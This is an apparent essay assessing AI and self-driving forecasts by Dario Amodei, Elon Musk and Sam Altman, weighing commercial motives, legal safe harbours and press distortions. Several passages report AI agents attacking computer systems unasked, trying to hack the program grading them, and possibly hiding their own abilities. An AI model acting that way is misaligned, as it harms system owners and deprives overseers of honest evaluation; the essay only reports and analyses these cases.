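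Immediately after giving his forecast on the podcast, Amodei told Patel that the system he had predicted might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. When Patel asked why, Amodei answered that a laboratory doesn't gain much from a machine that is better than an average person at everything, because the laboratory needs one that can speed up the work of the thousand best experts. He also said that companies take a long time to fit even a capable chatbot into their work.

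Another part of the same conversation supports the critic. A few minutes earlier, Amodei had listed several other thresholds, including AI taking over research from humans and AI matching the economic output of an average person. He said the answer was different for each, "although I suspect they will all come within a few years". He may have meant within a few years of 2023, in which case he expected something close to powerful AI by about 2026 or 2027, and his subsequent forecasts put it slightly later. Or he may have meant within a few years of one another, in which case he gave no date.

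Amodei's forecast moved only if both predictions had the same target. In that case, the date slipped from August 2025 at the earliest to January 2027, a delay of 17 months in the 17 months between them, as the critic suspected. His later forecasts favour the view that the targets were different, since his date for powerful AI didn't change over the following year. But two forecasts weren't enough to settle the matter in April 2025, and the critic was reasonable to be wary.

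The date Amodei gave in his 2023 forecast has also passed. In early 2026 Patel reminded him of the forecast and told him "You were right". This is an interviewer's judgment, not the result of an hour-long test with strangers, but Patel had no reason to be generous, because the outcome had disappointed him. He had assumed that a machine with those conversational skills could automate large parts of white-collar work. Amodei had warned him in 2023 that it might not be able to, and deserves credit for both the warning and the date.

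Amodei's forecasts of powerful AI have not yet been resolved. AI has met one part of the definition by proving unsolved mathematical theorems, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he wrote only that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain". He told Patel that if a country of geniuses existed in a data centre, everyone in Washington would know it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, raises the possibility that a company might hide such a system, or that the system might hide its own abilities. In either case, outsiders could not tell on time whether the forecast had come true.

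### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made his most famous forecast on 10 March 2025, when Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked him whether AI would make workers more productive or leave them idle. Amodei used programming as his example. He thought that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether the design was secure, but he expected AI to take over those tasks eventually too.

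The first deadline was therefore 10 September 2025 and the second was 10 March 2026. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, but Froman had asked about employment in general and Amodei went on to talk about every industry, so most listeners would have understood him to mean code in general.

On that reading he was wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores well-known predictions, marks this one as missed. Taylor graded it "False in the relevant sense" and added that the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. Taylor also graded Taylor's own 2023 prediction as a miss because it underestimated language models.

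Readers of Taylor's list disagreed about how to measure the share of code. One thought that counting lines was a natural way to interpret "90 percent of the code", even if it is a poor way to measure work. Someone objected in reply that anybody can write a short script that produces huge numbers of worthless lines, and suggested counting the code that large technology companies adopt. By that measure, the share was probably below 90% at the deadline. Another reader suggested counting "economically useful code". Somebody linked to an analysis that concluded the forecast had failed even for lines of code at Anthropic.

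In his second interview with Patel, Amodei defended the forecast by narrowing it. He said it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. He also said he had made it "eight or nine months ago", but it had been nearly eleven. That error would move the deadline from September to November or December 2025, a significant shift for such a short forecast.

There is better evidence for Anthropic than for anyone else, but it comes from after the deadline. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Amodei's own essay that month said only that AI was writing "much of the code" there. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its share sale documents that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, a year after the forecast's deadline. We can't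 tell from that figure when the share first passed 90%.

| Whose code | By the deadline of September 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Disputed | 90% in January 2026, according to Axios; over 90% in September 2026, according to the company |
| Large technology companies' | Probably false | Unclear |
| Everyone's | Almost certainly false | Unclear |

Anthropic's success doesn't make the broad version of the forecast true, because one company writes so little of the world's software. If its engineers produced one in every thousand new lines, raising AI's share of their work from nothing to 90% would raise its share of the world's new code by only 0.09 percentage points. Anthropic's engineers also get the newest Claude models early and have an obvious reason to use their own product, so the company's figures are a better guide to what other companies might do later than to what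 they were already doing.

The fairest verdict is that the forecast failed as most people understood it, but came true at Anthropic either on time or up to a few months late. The twelve-month forecast did worse, because even at Anthropic, the company most likely to get there first, the figure was "over 90%" in September 2026, not "essentially all" by March. However, that forecast was a weaker claim, since Amodei had said only that it "may" happen.

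Many people also heard a forecast about jobs. Amodei complained to Patel that they thought he meant companies would need 90% fewer engineers. In a footnote to the January 2026 essay he separated writing all the code from doing a software engineer's whole job, which also includes testing, installing software and managing computers in the cloud. For Patel he arranged the possibilities in order:

- AI writes 90% of the lines.
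- AI writes all the lines.
- AI does 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish.
- AI does all of today's tasks.
- Demand for engineers falls by 90%.

He called the first of these "a very weak criterion". Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, have written all of those instructions for decades.

The arithmetic supports Amodei here. His forecast sounded like the end of a profession, but it was compatible with a modest gain in productivity. Suppose an engineer spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI takes over nine tenths of that. The same work now takes 32.8 hours, which makes the engineer about 22% faster, or less after counting the time spent checking the AI's code. In early 2026, Amodei himself estimated that coding models sped up work by 15% to 20%. He put the gain six months earlier, around the forecast's deadline,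 at about 5%, which a manager might not have noticed.

### The internet in six to twelve months

In his September 2026 warning, Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. The attack, which he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, did little economic damage. The agents had also tried to hack into the program that was grading their work.

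Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same bad tendencies might be able to take over the whole internet. It would use a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was forecasting what the swarm could do, not that it would attack, and his forecast applied only if companies failed to fix the agents' behaviour.

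Journalists shortened this forecast. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) said that swarms could take over the internet "as soon as six months from now", which keeps only the near end of Amodei's range. The Associated Press article *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) kept the range but left out that Amodei had called it a worry. Three days after the essay appeared, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that experts doubted whether such a takeover was feasible.

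The deadline for this forecast falls between March and September 2027, but the forecast may be impossible to score even then. If no swarm takes over the internet, AI may have lacked the ability, or companies may have trained their agents better, perhaps because they listened to Amodei. Edward Feigenbaum's warning about Japanese computers in the 1980s was hard to score for the same reason. Amodei's forecast would be easier to check if he had named a test, such as agents taking control of a copy of a large network in a laboratory.

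This forecast also has a much shorter horizon than most of his others, and he made it in an essay where he asked people to act quickly. That might be a venue effect, since a danger five years away would hardly justify an immediate slowdown. But the causation could equally run the other way, because someone convinced that a danger is six months away is likely to write an essay about it.

### Commercial interest and early belief

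In a 2025 interview, Froman put to Amodei the cynic's view that Anthropic's talk of a mission was "all marketing". The commercial interpretation of Amodei's forecasts is the same one Taylor applied to entrepreneurs in general, that predicting near dates brings in money.

Warnings about AI can also help a company attract customers. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, because the company emphasises safety to win business customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related point about the September essay. Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and it was preparing to sell shares while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. An industry-wide slowdown could help whichever company was ahead. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more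 dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

In 2024 Amodei gave several reasons why he and Anthropic hadn't talked much about AI's benefits. One was to avoid sounding like propagandists. He added that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", which means promoting something you have a financial stake in. This caution is sensible, but it applies only to talk about benefits. If danger is also part of the sales pitch, talking mostly about risks doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

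We can't tell from the table's fundraising column whether raising money affected Amodei's forecasts. At every date Anthropic was raising money, had just finished or was about to start, so there are no quiet periods to compare with. The closest thing to a test is early 2025, when Amodei said two to three years in January, while the company was reportedly talking to investors, and two to four years in March, a week after it announced the deal. The forecast lengthened after the deal, as a cynic would predict, but only by one year at the far end of the range, and he qualified that year with "maybe". Anthropic's much bolder submission to the government also came after the deal.

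One reason to think Amodei's forecasts are sincere is that, by his account, he formed his view of AI progress long before he co-founded Anthropic, which he did after leaving OpenAI at the end of 2020. He told Patel in 2023 that the view developed gradually between 2014 and 2017. At the Chinese technology company Baidu, where his job was to build the best possible speech recognition system, he found that the model kept improving in a regular way as he added layers, trained it for longer and gave it more data. He then saw the same pattern in video games and robotics, and concluded that scaling up simple methods would work broadly. He says he wrote this down in 2017 in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis".

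Most of this is his own recollection, given after he had a company to promote. He has also described the beginning differently, saying in 2026 that when he first saw the scaling "back in 2019" he thought it was a 50/50 proposition. He may have meant language models in particular, in which case the two accounts would be consistent. His public work on AI safety is firmer evidence. In 2016 he was lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper on preventing accidents, so he took the risks seriously years before warning about them could help him sell anything.

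Some of Amodei's future colleagues held similar views early on. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls meeting Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who later shaped Claude's personality, at a conference in 2015. He wrote a sceptical article about the event and now says it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. He doesn't discuss Amodei, and he now works for a funder of AI safety research, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate his own mistake. His account makes it less likely that Anthropic's founders invented their beliefs to suit the business.

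Amodei also points to decisions that cost Anthropic money. He told Froman that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it wasn't sure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race. Anthropic also paid for years of research on how models work internally, which had no commercial value at first. These choices are evidence that he worries about safety, but weaker evidence that he believes the dates he gives, since someone who expected powerful AI in 2045 might have made them too.

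Anthropic's spending on computing power is a better test of Amodei's predicted dates. Patel asked why, if a "country of geniuses" was so close, the company wasn't buying as much computing power as it could. Amodei replied that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, but he has to order data centres a year or two ahead. If he bought $1 trillion a year of computing power and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, the company would go bankrupt. He added that powerful AI might exist for one to five years before it brought in trillions of dollars in revenue, because businesses take time to adopt it.

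This answer is consistent with his 2023 remarks about companies being slow to use chatbots, so he didn't invent it to avoid an awkward question. The odds he gave Patel would justify the same caution even if adoption were instant. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of powerful AI within three years and orders computers as though it were certain has about an even chance of ruin. Anthropic's purchases therefore fit the uncertain forecast he gave on the podcast better than the confident forecast reported in headlines.

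Early belief doesn't rule out commercial bias. People who expected AI to transform the world had the best reason to start an AI company, and starting one gave them a reason to keep expecting it. A forecast recorded before 2021 would help separate the two, because it would show how soon Amodei expected powerful AI when he had no company to fund. He told Froman in 2025 that in 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that within five years AI models would earn billions of dollars, help people write code and talk like human beings. All of that happened roughly on time, but he was describing the prediction after it had come true.

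## Elon Musk's dates for self-driving cars and new AI models

The forum critic who doubted Amodei's consistency compared him to Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the AI developer xAI. Musk has been promising self-driving cars for more than ten years, and Tesla began selling an option called Full Self-Driving in 2016, before its cars could drive themselves. His forecasts are easier to judge than Amodei's because nearly all of them include a year and anyone can see whether a car still needs a driver.

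### A decade of deadlines

The table lists Musk's main forecasts, leaving out some repeats. Each horizon runs to the last date that would have counted as success.

| Date | Venue | What Musk forecast | Deadline | Horizon (months) | By the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2015 | Launch of Autopilot | Full autonomy | Oct 2018 | 36 | No |
| Dec 2015 | Magazine interview | "Complete autonomy" | Dec 2017 | 24 | No |
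| Jun 2016 | Conference interview | The same | Jun 2018 | 24 | No |
| Oct 2016 | Launch of new hardware | A demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | 14 | No |
| Feb 2018 | Earnings call | A coast-to-coast drive | Aug 2018 | 6 | No |
| Nov 2018 | Podcast | Full self-driving | End of 2019 | 14 | No |
| Apr 2019 | Investor event | Over a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | 20 | None |
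| Jul 2020 | AI conference | Basic functions of a car that can drive anywhere | End of 2020 | 6 | No |
| Jan 2021 | Earnings call | A car more reliable than a human driver | End of 2021 | 11 | No |
| Aug 2022 | Energy conference | Self-driving in wide release in the US | End of 2022 | 4 | Yes, but drivers had to supervise it |
| May 2023 | Television interview | Full autonomy | End of 2023 | 8 | No |
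| Oct 2024 | Launch of the Cybercab | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | End of 2025 | 15 | No |
| Jan 2025 | Earnings call | A paid driverless service in Austin | Jun 2025 | 5 | Opened with a safety monitor in each car |
| Apr 2025 | Earnings call | Owners asleep in their cars in many cities | End of 2025 | 8 | No |
| Jan 2026 | Earnings call | Driverless cars in a quarter to half of the US | End of 2026 | 11 | Eight metropolitan areas by early December |

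Critics say that full self-driving has always been about a year away. That is roughly right from late 2016 onwards, when the median horizon in the table is nine and a half months. But Musk started at three years and came down to 14 months within a year, so at first he did behave like someone with a date in mind. After that, his deadline moved back almost as fast as time passed. In the nearly six and a half years between November 2018 and April 2025, it moved six years, from the end of 2019 to the end of 2025.

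A forecaster can honestly repeat "about twenty years" for a decade much more easily than "one year". Musk predicted self-driving cars by the end of 2019, then 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023. If each deadline had an even chance of being met, he would miss all five one time in 32, and he claimed odds far better than even. In February 2019 he said he was certain, and added "That is not a question mark." The misses probably had a common cause, which makes five in a row more likely than one in 32, but a careful forecaster would have lengthened the horizon after two or three.

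Musk's predictions changed little with his audience. Within about nine weeks in 2023, he gave the same end-of-year deadline to a television interviewer, an AI conference in Shanghai and investors on an earnings call. He gave the investors an extra caveat: "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time."

The kind of forecast mattered more. Musk did best when he predicted something that Tesla could decide to do, such as releasing software or opening a service in Austin, and worst when he predicted how good the software would be. A company can meet a launch date with a weaker product, as Tesla did in 2022 and in June 2025.

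### The service in late 2026

By early December 2026, Tesla was carrying passengers with no one in the car to supervise in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida, though its San Francisco service still used safety drivers. It had removed the safety monitors from some Austin cars in January. Seven months later, in August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without them.

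The service is much smaller than Musk promised. On 4 December, Texas's register of driverless cars listed 1,958 Tesla vehicles, about 0.2% of the million he had forecast for 2020. Tesla says its robotaxis have driven 10 million autonomous miles, but it hasn't said whether that includes supervised miles. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has passed 200 million, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. In October, Musk declared victory in Austin after Tesla's cars drove more miles there than Waymo's in a single week. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles nationally.

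Tesla owners still have to watch the road. Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that private buyers might receive the Cybercab, a two-seater without pedals, by the end of the year but wouldn't yet be able to use it.

If the first unsupervised rides in January 2026 count as success, the three years Musk forecast in 2015 turned out to be a little over ten. That is 3.4 times as long as he predicted, a slightly smaller error than in Herbert Simon's chess prediction. The 14 months he forecast in November 2018 turned out to be 86, about six times as long. His forecasts therefore became proportionally less accurate as the real date approached.

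### What Tesla told California

Engineers rate driving systems from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes but a person must supervise it constantly, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere without help. On Tesla's January 2021 earnings call, Musk said he was "highly confident" that its cars would drive themselves more reliably than a human that year, and he also tweeted about it.

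On 9 March, officials at California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked CJ Moore, a director of Tesla's Autopilot software, about these claims. One official wrote in a memo that "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021). Insurance Journal's *Tesla Memo Says Fully Driverless Technology May Not Be Ready* (2021) reported that the memo put Tesla at Level 2 and recorded the company's explanation that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement. The memo became public only because PlainSite, a legal transparency group, obtained it through a freedom of information request.

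This is one of the clearest venue effects on record, since investors and regulators heard about the same software less than six weeks apart. But the speakers were different people, and the memo is an official's summary of a call, not a transcript. Tesla also had a reason to be modest with regulators, because California requires permits and test reports for cars that drive themselves but not for Level 2 systems. Electrek noted that Tesla had also described its software more cautiously in earlier emails to the department. Still, the modest description was correct, and no Tesla was self-driving by the end of the year.

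Musk could have been honest but misled by extrapolation. Suppose a car needs help every 10 miles and improves tenfold each year. After two years, it goes 1,000 miles between mistakes. Its owner may drive for a month without touching the wheel and conclude that the problem is nearly solved. But if matching a human requires 500,000 miles between mistakes, the car needs another 2.7 years even at that rapid pace. Musk understood the principle, telling a TED audience in 2017 that working 99.9% of the time wouldn't be good enough to let anyone sleep at the wheel.

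### Safe harbour and puffery

Investors who lose money on shares can sue a US company for misleading them, but a forecast that turned out wrong is not enough to win. They have to show that the statement was false or misleading when it was made, and that the speaker intended to deceive or was deliberately reckless, which lawyers call scienter.

Congress added further protection in 1995 with a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, meaning those about a company's plans or expectations. The safe harbour covers a forecast that comes with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or one that the speaker didn't know to be false. It doesn't apply to a company's first sale of shares to the public. Courts also dismiss claims over puffery, which is praise or optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

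Tesla had already benefited from the safe harbour in a case about factory output. Musk had said in 2017 that Tesla would be able to make 5,000 cars a week, and factory staff had told him the goal was unreasonable. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled for Tesla anyway in January 2021. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* explains that internal disagreement alone doesn't prove intent.

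Shareholders sued over the self-driving forecasts in 2023. District judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed their case in September 2024, finding most of the statements protected by the safe harbour, too general, or not false when made (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed*, 2024). One statement was that the technology would be ready "aspirationally by the end of the year". Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense* quotes the judge's view that such statements were too vague for investors to rely on, and calls this an odd thing for Musk to celebrate.

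The shareholders appealed and lost again in December 2025. In the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), three judges held that at least four of Musk's eight statements about timing were clearly opinions, so the shareholders had to give reasons to think that he didn't honestly believe them or had made them misleading by leaving out facts. The shareholders had cited Tesla's dealings with the California officials, but the judges said that letters from late 2020 and March 2021 couldn't show that earlier statements were false, and that Tesla had never told the state the timeline was impossible. Musk had also sold a large share of his available stock, but the judges thought he might have needed cash to buy Twitter.

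The court considered whether the shareholders had described a fraud, a much narrower question than whether the forecasts deserved belief. Readers can discount the 2021 forecast because a director of the software doubted it, even without proof that Musk was lying.

| What an executive says | What suing investors would usually have to show |
|---|---|
| "The car drives itself today" | That it doesn't, and that the executive knew this or was deliberately reckless |
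| "I think it will by December" | That the executive didn't believe it, or hid facts that undercut it |
| "It will by December", with proper warnings | Almost nothing would be enough |
| "We're on track" | Nothing, because it is too vague |

These rules make it much riskier to exaggerate what a product does now than what it will do next year. They also reward phrasing such as "I think" and "aspirationally", which listeners tend to ignore and newspapers tend to cut. The rules have a good reason behind them, because if companies had to pay for every wrong forecast, they would stop publishing forecasts and investors would know less. But the rules treat a forecaster's eighth missed deadline much like the first, unless somebody finds evidence of what the forecaster privately believed.

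Investors may rely on these forecasts more than the term "puffery" implies. Videos of the Austin test in June 2025 showed robotaxis speeding and entering the wrong lane, and Tesla's shares lost 6.1%, or about $68 billion, in two trading days, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Other news may have contributed to the fall, which led to a second shareholder suit, in Texas. Tesla asked the court to dismiss that suit in April 2026, arguing that it had already beaten "nearly identical allegations" (Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al*).

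Customers had a better chance of holding Tesla to its word because they complained about a statement of present fact, which was the claim on Tesla's website that cars built since October 2016 contained all the hardware needed for full self-driving. The law blog post *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) notes that Tesla doesn't pay for traditional advertising and reaches buyers through its website, its events and Musk's Twitter account. Musk's public remarks therefore also work as advertisements.

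A judge allowed thousands of California buyers to sue together in August 2025, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in October 2026 because the buyers couldn't show that all of them had seen the statement. The case continues, and the court hasn't decided whether the statement was false (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026)). The ruling could make being wrong less expensive. If 3,000 buyers each lost $8,000, they could claim $24 million together, but few would hire a lawyer to recover $8,000 alone.

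### AGI and the next Grok

Musk has made similar forecasts about AI. In April 2024 he told an interviewer that AI smarter than any human would probably exist the next year, or within two years. AI Forecast Ledger uses the end of 2025 as the deadline and marks the forecast as missed. That deadline ignores the "within two years" part of his answer, but no such system had appeared by April 2026, when the two years ended.

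In September 2026 someone on X asked Musk how close Grok 4.8, xAI's next language model, would come to AGI. He replied that Grok 5 would be the model to reach it, but didn't define AGI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 also reported, in *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), that Musk said Grok 4.7 roughly equalled Anthropic's Opus 5.0, Grok 4.9 might match the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Grok 5 might surpass everything.

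The release dates slipped too. In June, Musk promised a new model every month, according to 钛媒体's *马斯克：Grok 4.5接近Opus，每月发一个新模型，AI圈要变天？*. If Grok 4.5 was the June model and each new model raised the version number by 0.1, Grok 4.8 was due in September. It was still unreleased on 10 November, when Musk wrote that it was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026)).

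Many executives would have said nothing about a rival's better product, so Musk deserves some credit for candour. He also risked little by admitting the weakness, since anyone could have checked a boast by comparing the two models once Grok 4.8 came out. The admission made his promise about Grok 5 sound more credible and gave customers a reason to wait.

This promise is easier to check than most of what Musk has said about AGI. He named a rival model that testers can run beside Grok 5, and the deadline falls between 10 January and 10 February 2027. But he didn't name a test, so the two companies could still disagree about the result. The promise is also smaller than the one he made in September. Other developers will probably have released newer models by February, so Grok 5 could beat Opus 5.5 on time and still not be the best model available.

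## Forecasts at business events and around funding rounds: Altman, Hassabis and Hinton

OpenAI has spent far more than it earns, so its chief executive, Sam Altman, has had to keep persuading investors that much better AI is coming, whereas Elon Musk could sell cars whether or not they drove themselves. Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory Google DeepMind, gets his budget from Google. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, worked part-time for Google when he made his best-known forecast in 2016, but he had no company to fund. If needing money leads people to predict that AI will advance sooner, Altman's predictions should be the earliest of the three, and earlier still when OpenAI is raising money.

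### Altman's dates and OpenAI's money

| Date and setting | What Altman forecast | How sure he was | Horizon | OpenAI's fundraising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, essay | Superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) | "Possible" | "A few thousand days" | Announced $6.6 billion the next month |
| January 2025, essay | AI agents joining the workforce | "May" | Under 1 year | Reportedly in talks with SoftBank later that month |
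| January 2025, magazine interview | AGI | "Probably" | Up to 4 years | As above |
| May 2025, investors' event | Robots with serious economic value | A "guess" | About 2 years (2027) | Had announced $40 billion in March |
| June 2025, start-up event | "Unimaginable" superintelligence | Unless something goes "hugely wrong" | 10 to 20 years | Still collecting the $40 billion |
| September 2025, interview in Berlin | Models that do things people can't | "Very surprised" if not | About 5 years (2030) | Announcing data-centre deals |
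| February 2026, summit in New Delhi | Early superintelligence | "May" | About 2 years (2028) | Announced $110 billion later that month |
| July 2026, investors' podcast | A mass-market breakthrough for robots | No hedge reported | 2 to 3 years | Had filed in June to sell shares to the public |
| August 2026, magazine interview | An internal system he would call AGI | No hedge reported | 4 months | As above |

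Altman's predicted date for superintelligence did move closer. Fortune (2024) calculated that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 days is almost 14, so his first forecast pointed to somewhere between 2030 and 2038. Seventeen months later he was talking about 2028. He made both forecasts within weeks of announcing a large investment, but this is weak evidence that fundraising influenced them. Experts in general also shortened their timelines over those months and, as with Anthropic, there are hardly any months without funding news to compare.

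Altman's June 2025 forecast is difficult to reconcile with the cynical view that fundraising leads people to predict earlier dates. In Metacast's podcast transcript *Sam Altman*, he told founders that superintelligence would arrive "in 10 or 20 years" and that there had never been a better time to start a company. OpenAI was still collecting investors' money at the time. A later date may have suited this audience, since founders need some years in which a new company is worth having. He may also have been giving a date by which he was nearly certain superintelligence would arrive, which would be later than his best guess.

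December 2024 was the closest to a quiet month for OpenAI's fundraising, after one round had closed and before reports of the next. Alex Heath reported for The Verge that Altman, speaking at a New York Times business conference that month, guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". He gave no date. OpenAI also had a contractual reason to set a low bar for AGI. According to Fortune (2024), its board decided when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before that point. An early declaration would have let OpenAI keep its best systems from Microsoft, its largest backer. The two companies have since agreed to let an expert panel verify any declaration that OpenAI has reached AGI.

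### The same three years, for investors and for readers

The best comparison of venues comes from May and June 2025. At an event run by the investment firm Sequoia, an audience member asked Sam Altman where value would come from over the next twelve months. Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* records his answer. He predicted that agents would do work in 2025, mostly coding, and that AI would discover new things in 2026, perhaps including very large scientific discoveries. In 2027, he said, robots would go "from a curiosity to a serious economic creator of value". He called this a guess off the top of his head.

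About five weeks later, Altman published an essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that predicted the same three developments in the same three years. The only real difference was that he had made a bigger economic claim about robots to the investors. He told them that robots would matter to the economy, but in the essay he wrote only that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world.

He was cautious elsewhere in the essay too. Fortune (2025) points out that he was talking only about researchers using AI to build better AI, not yet about AI that improved itself without help.

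The 2026 forecast came true in mathematics, where AI solved problems that had been open for decades. The forecast for robots has been pushed back. In July 2026 Altman told another investors' podcast that robots were two to three years from their equivalent of ChatGPT's launch, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. That means mid-2028 to mid-2029, although a popular breakthrough isn't quite the same as economic value.

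Altman's forecast about agents is harder to grade. He wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Futurism commented that the essay "dovetails perfectly" with OpenAI's need for money and computing power. AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as missed. The prediction that agents would join the workforce seems partly right, since coding agents became ordinary tools for programmers during 2025. The prediction that they would materially change output seems wrong for most companies. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 Thomson Reuters analysis that found some productivity gains at professional firms, but none large enough to cause mass layoffs. Strictly, a forecast that something "may" happen can't be wrong, so it is better to ask forecasters for a probability.

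In the July 2026 podcast, Altman recalled that in early 2025 OpenAI worried that its revenue wouldn't keep up with the computing power it was buying. It started consumer and media businesses partly to make sure the chips would be used. He said this now sounded absurd, because the industry's revenue had grown faster than anyone expected. If he remembers correctly, he was less sure of a quick commercial payoff than a reader of his January essay would have guessed, and he was too cautious about revenue.

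Journalist Kevin Roose's book about the AI companies reports a harsher view. According to the summary in *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), many of Altman's former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things. Their complaint is about his dealings with people in general, and his forecasts support it only weakly. The forecasts vary mostly because he changes what he is predicting (agents, AGI, superintelligence, robots), which makes him hard to pin down even when his dates are consistent.

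Altman has also acknowledged a model's limits at its launch. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he called it a significant step towards AGI but said it was "missing something quite important", such as the ability to keep learning after release (*‘It’s missing something’*, 2025). Customers could test the model that day, so they could easily have caught an exaggeration.

### How reporters changed Altman's forecasts

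Fortune's June 2026 story *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* was an update of an earlier article, so its forecast was not new. Quiroz-Gutierrez discloses in the last line that a version had appeared on 26 September 2025. The updated story still describes Altman as speaking at a Texas data centre "this week", although that event took place the previous September.

Altman made the original remark in Berlin, where he was collecting an award from the publisher Axel Springer. Reporters had to prod him for it, according to *When Sam Altman Predicts a ‘Superintelligence’ Might Arrive* (2025). He said he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there weren't models that "do things that we ourselves cannot do". This makes 2030 close to the latest date he expected, whereas the headline reads like a best guess. In the same interview, he said that in "another couple of years"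 AI might plausibly make discoveries that people couldn't make alone, and that he would start to call that superintelligence.

Anyone collecting Altman's 2026 forecasts could easily record 2030 from the recycled story, which would make his timeline look longer than it was. By then he had already told the New Delhi summit that early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that the recycled forecast came true about four years before his 2030 limit.

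Two publications made Altman's New Delhi forecast sound more certain than he did. Altman said that, "if we are right", data centres could hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) leaves out the "if". Fortune printed the whole sentence, but introduced it by saying that the world's intellect "will" live in data centres and surpass most humans. Altman was describing total capacity, which could exceed humanity's without any single program surpassing a person. For example, twenty billion copies of a program half as capable as a person would together have more capacity than eight billion people.

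Something similar happened to Altman's August 2026 admission. The podcaster David Senra had asked him about a claim by Tobi Lütke, head of the shopping-software company Shopify, that every business would be up for grabs in 2026. Altman disagreed. He said he had expected rapid disruption after GPT-4's release in 2023, but people kept buying from the same companies because "the economy just has so much inertia". He welcomed this because it would make the transition smoother, then said "we've all been too ambitious on timelines".

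The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* gives this context, but opens by saying that Altman thinks the industry has been too ambitious on "AI timelines". A reader who stopped there might conclude that he now expected AGI later, when he had said only that the economy would take longer to change. The article also notes that he didn't say how much longer, or which of OpenAI's own forecasts had been wrong.

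Altman's predicted date for AGI was getting closer. That same month he told Heath (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. The deadline is clear, but outsiders can't inspect an internal system, and Altman decides what to call it.

OpenAI was preparing to sell shares when Altman conceded that the economy was slow. This is only weak evidence against the idea that he always says what investors want to hear, since an investor could find his explanation encouraging. He blamed the delay mostly on "a product failure", meaning that the technology was ready and somebody only had to find the right way to present it.

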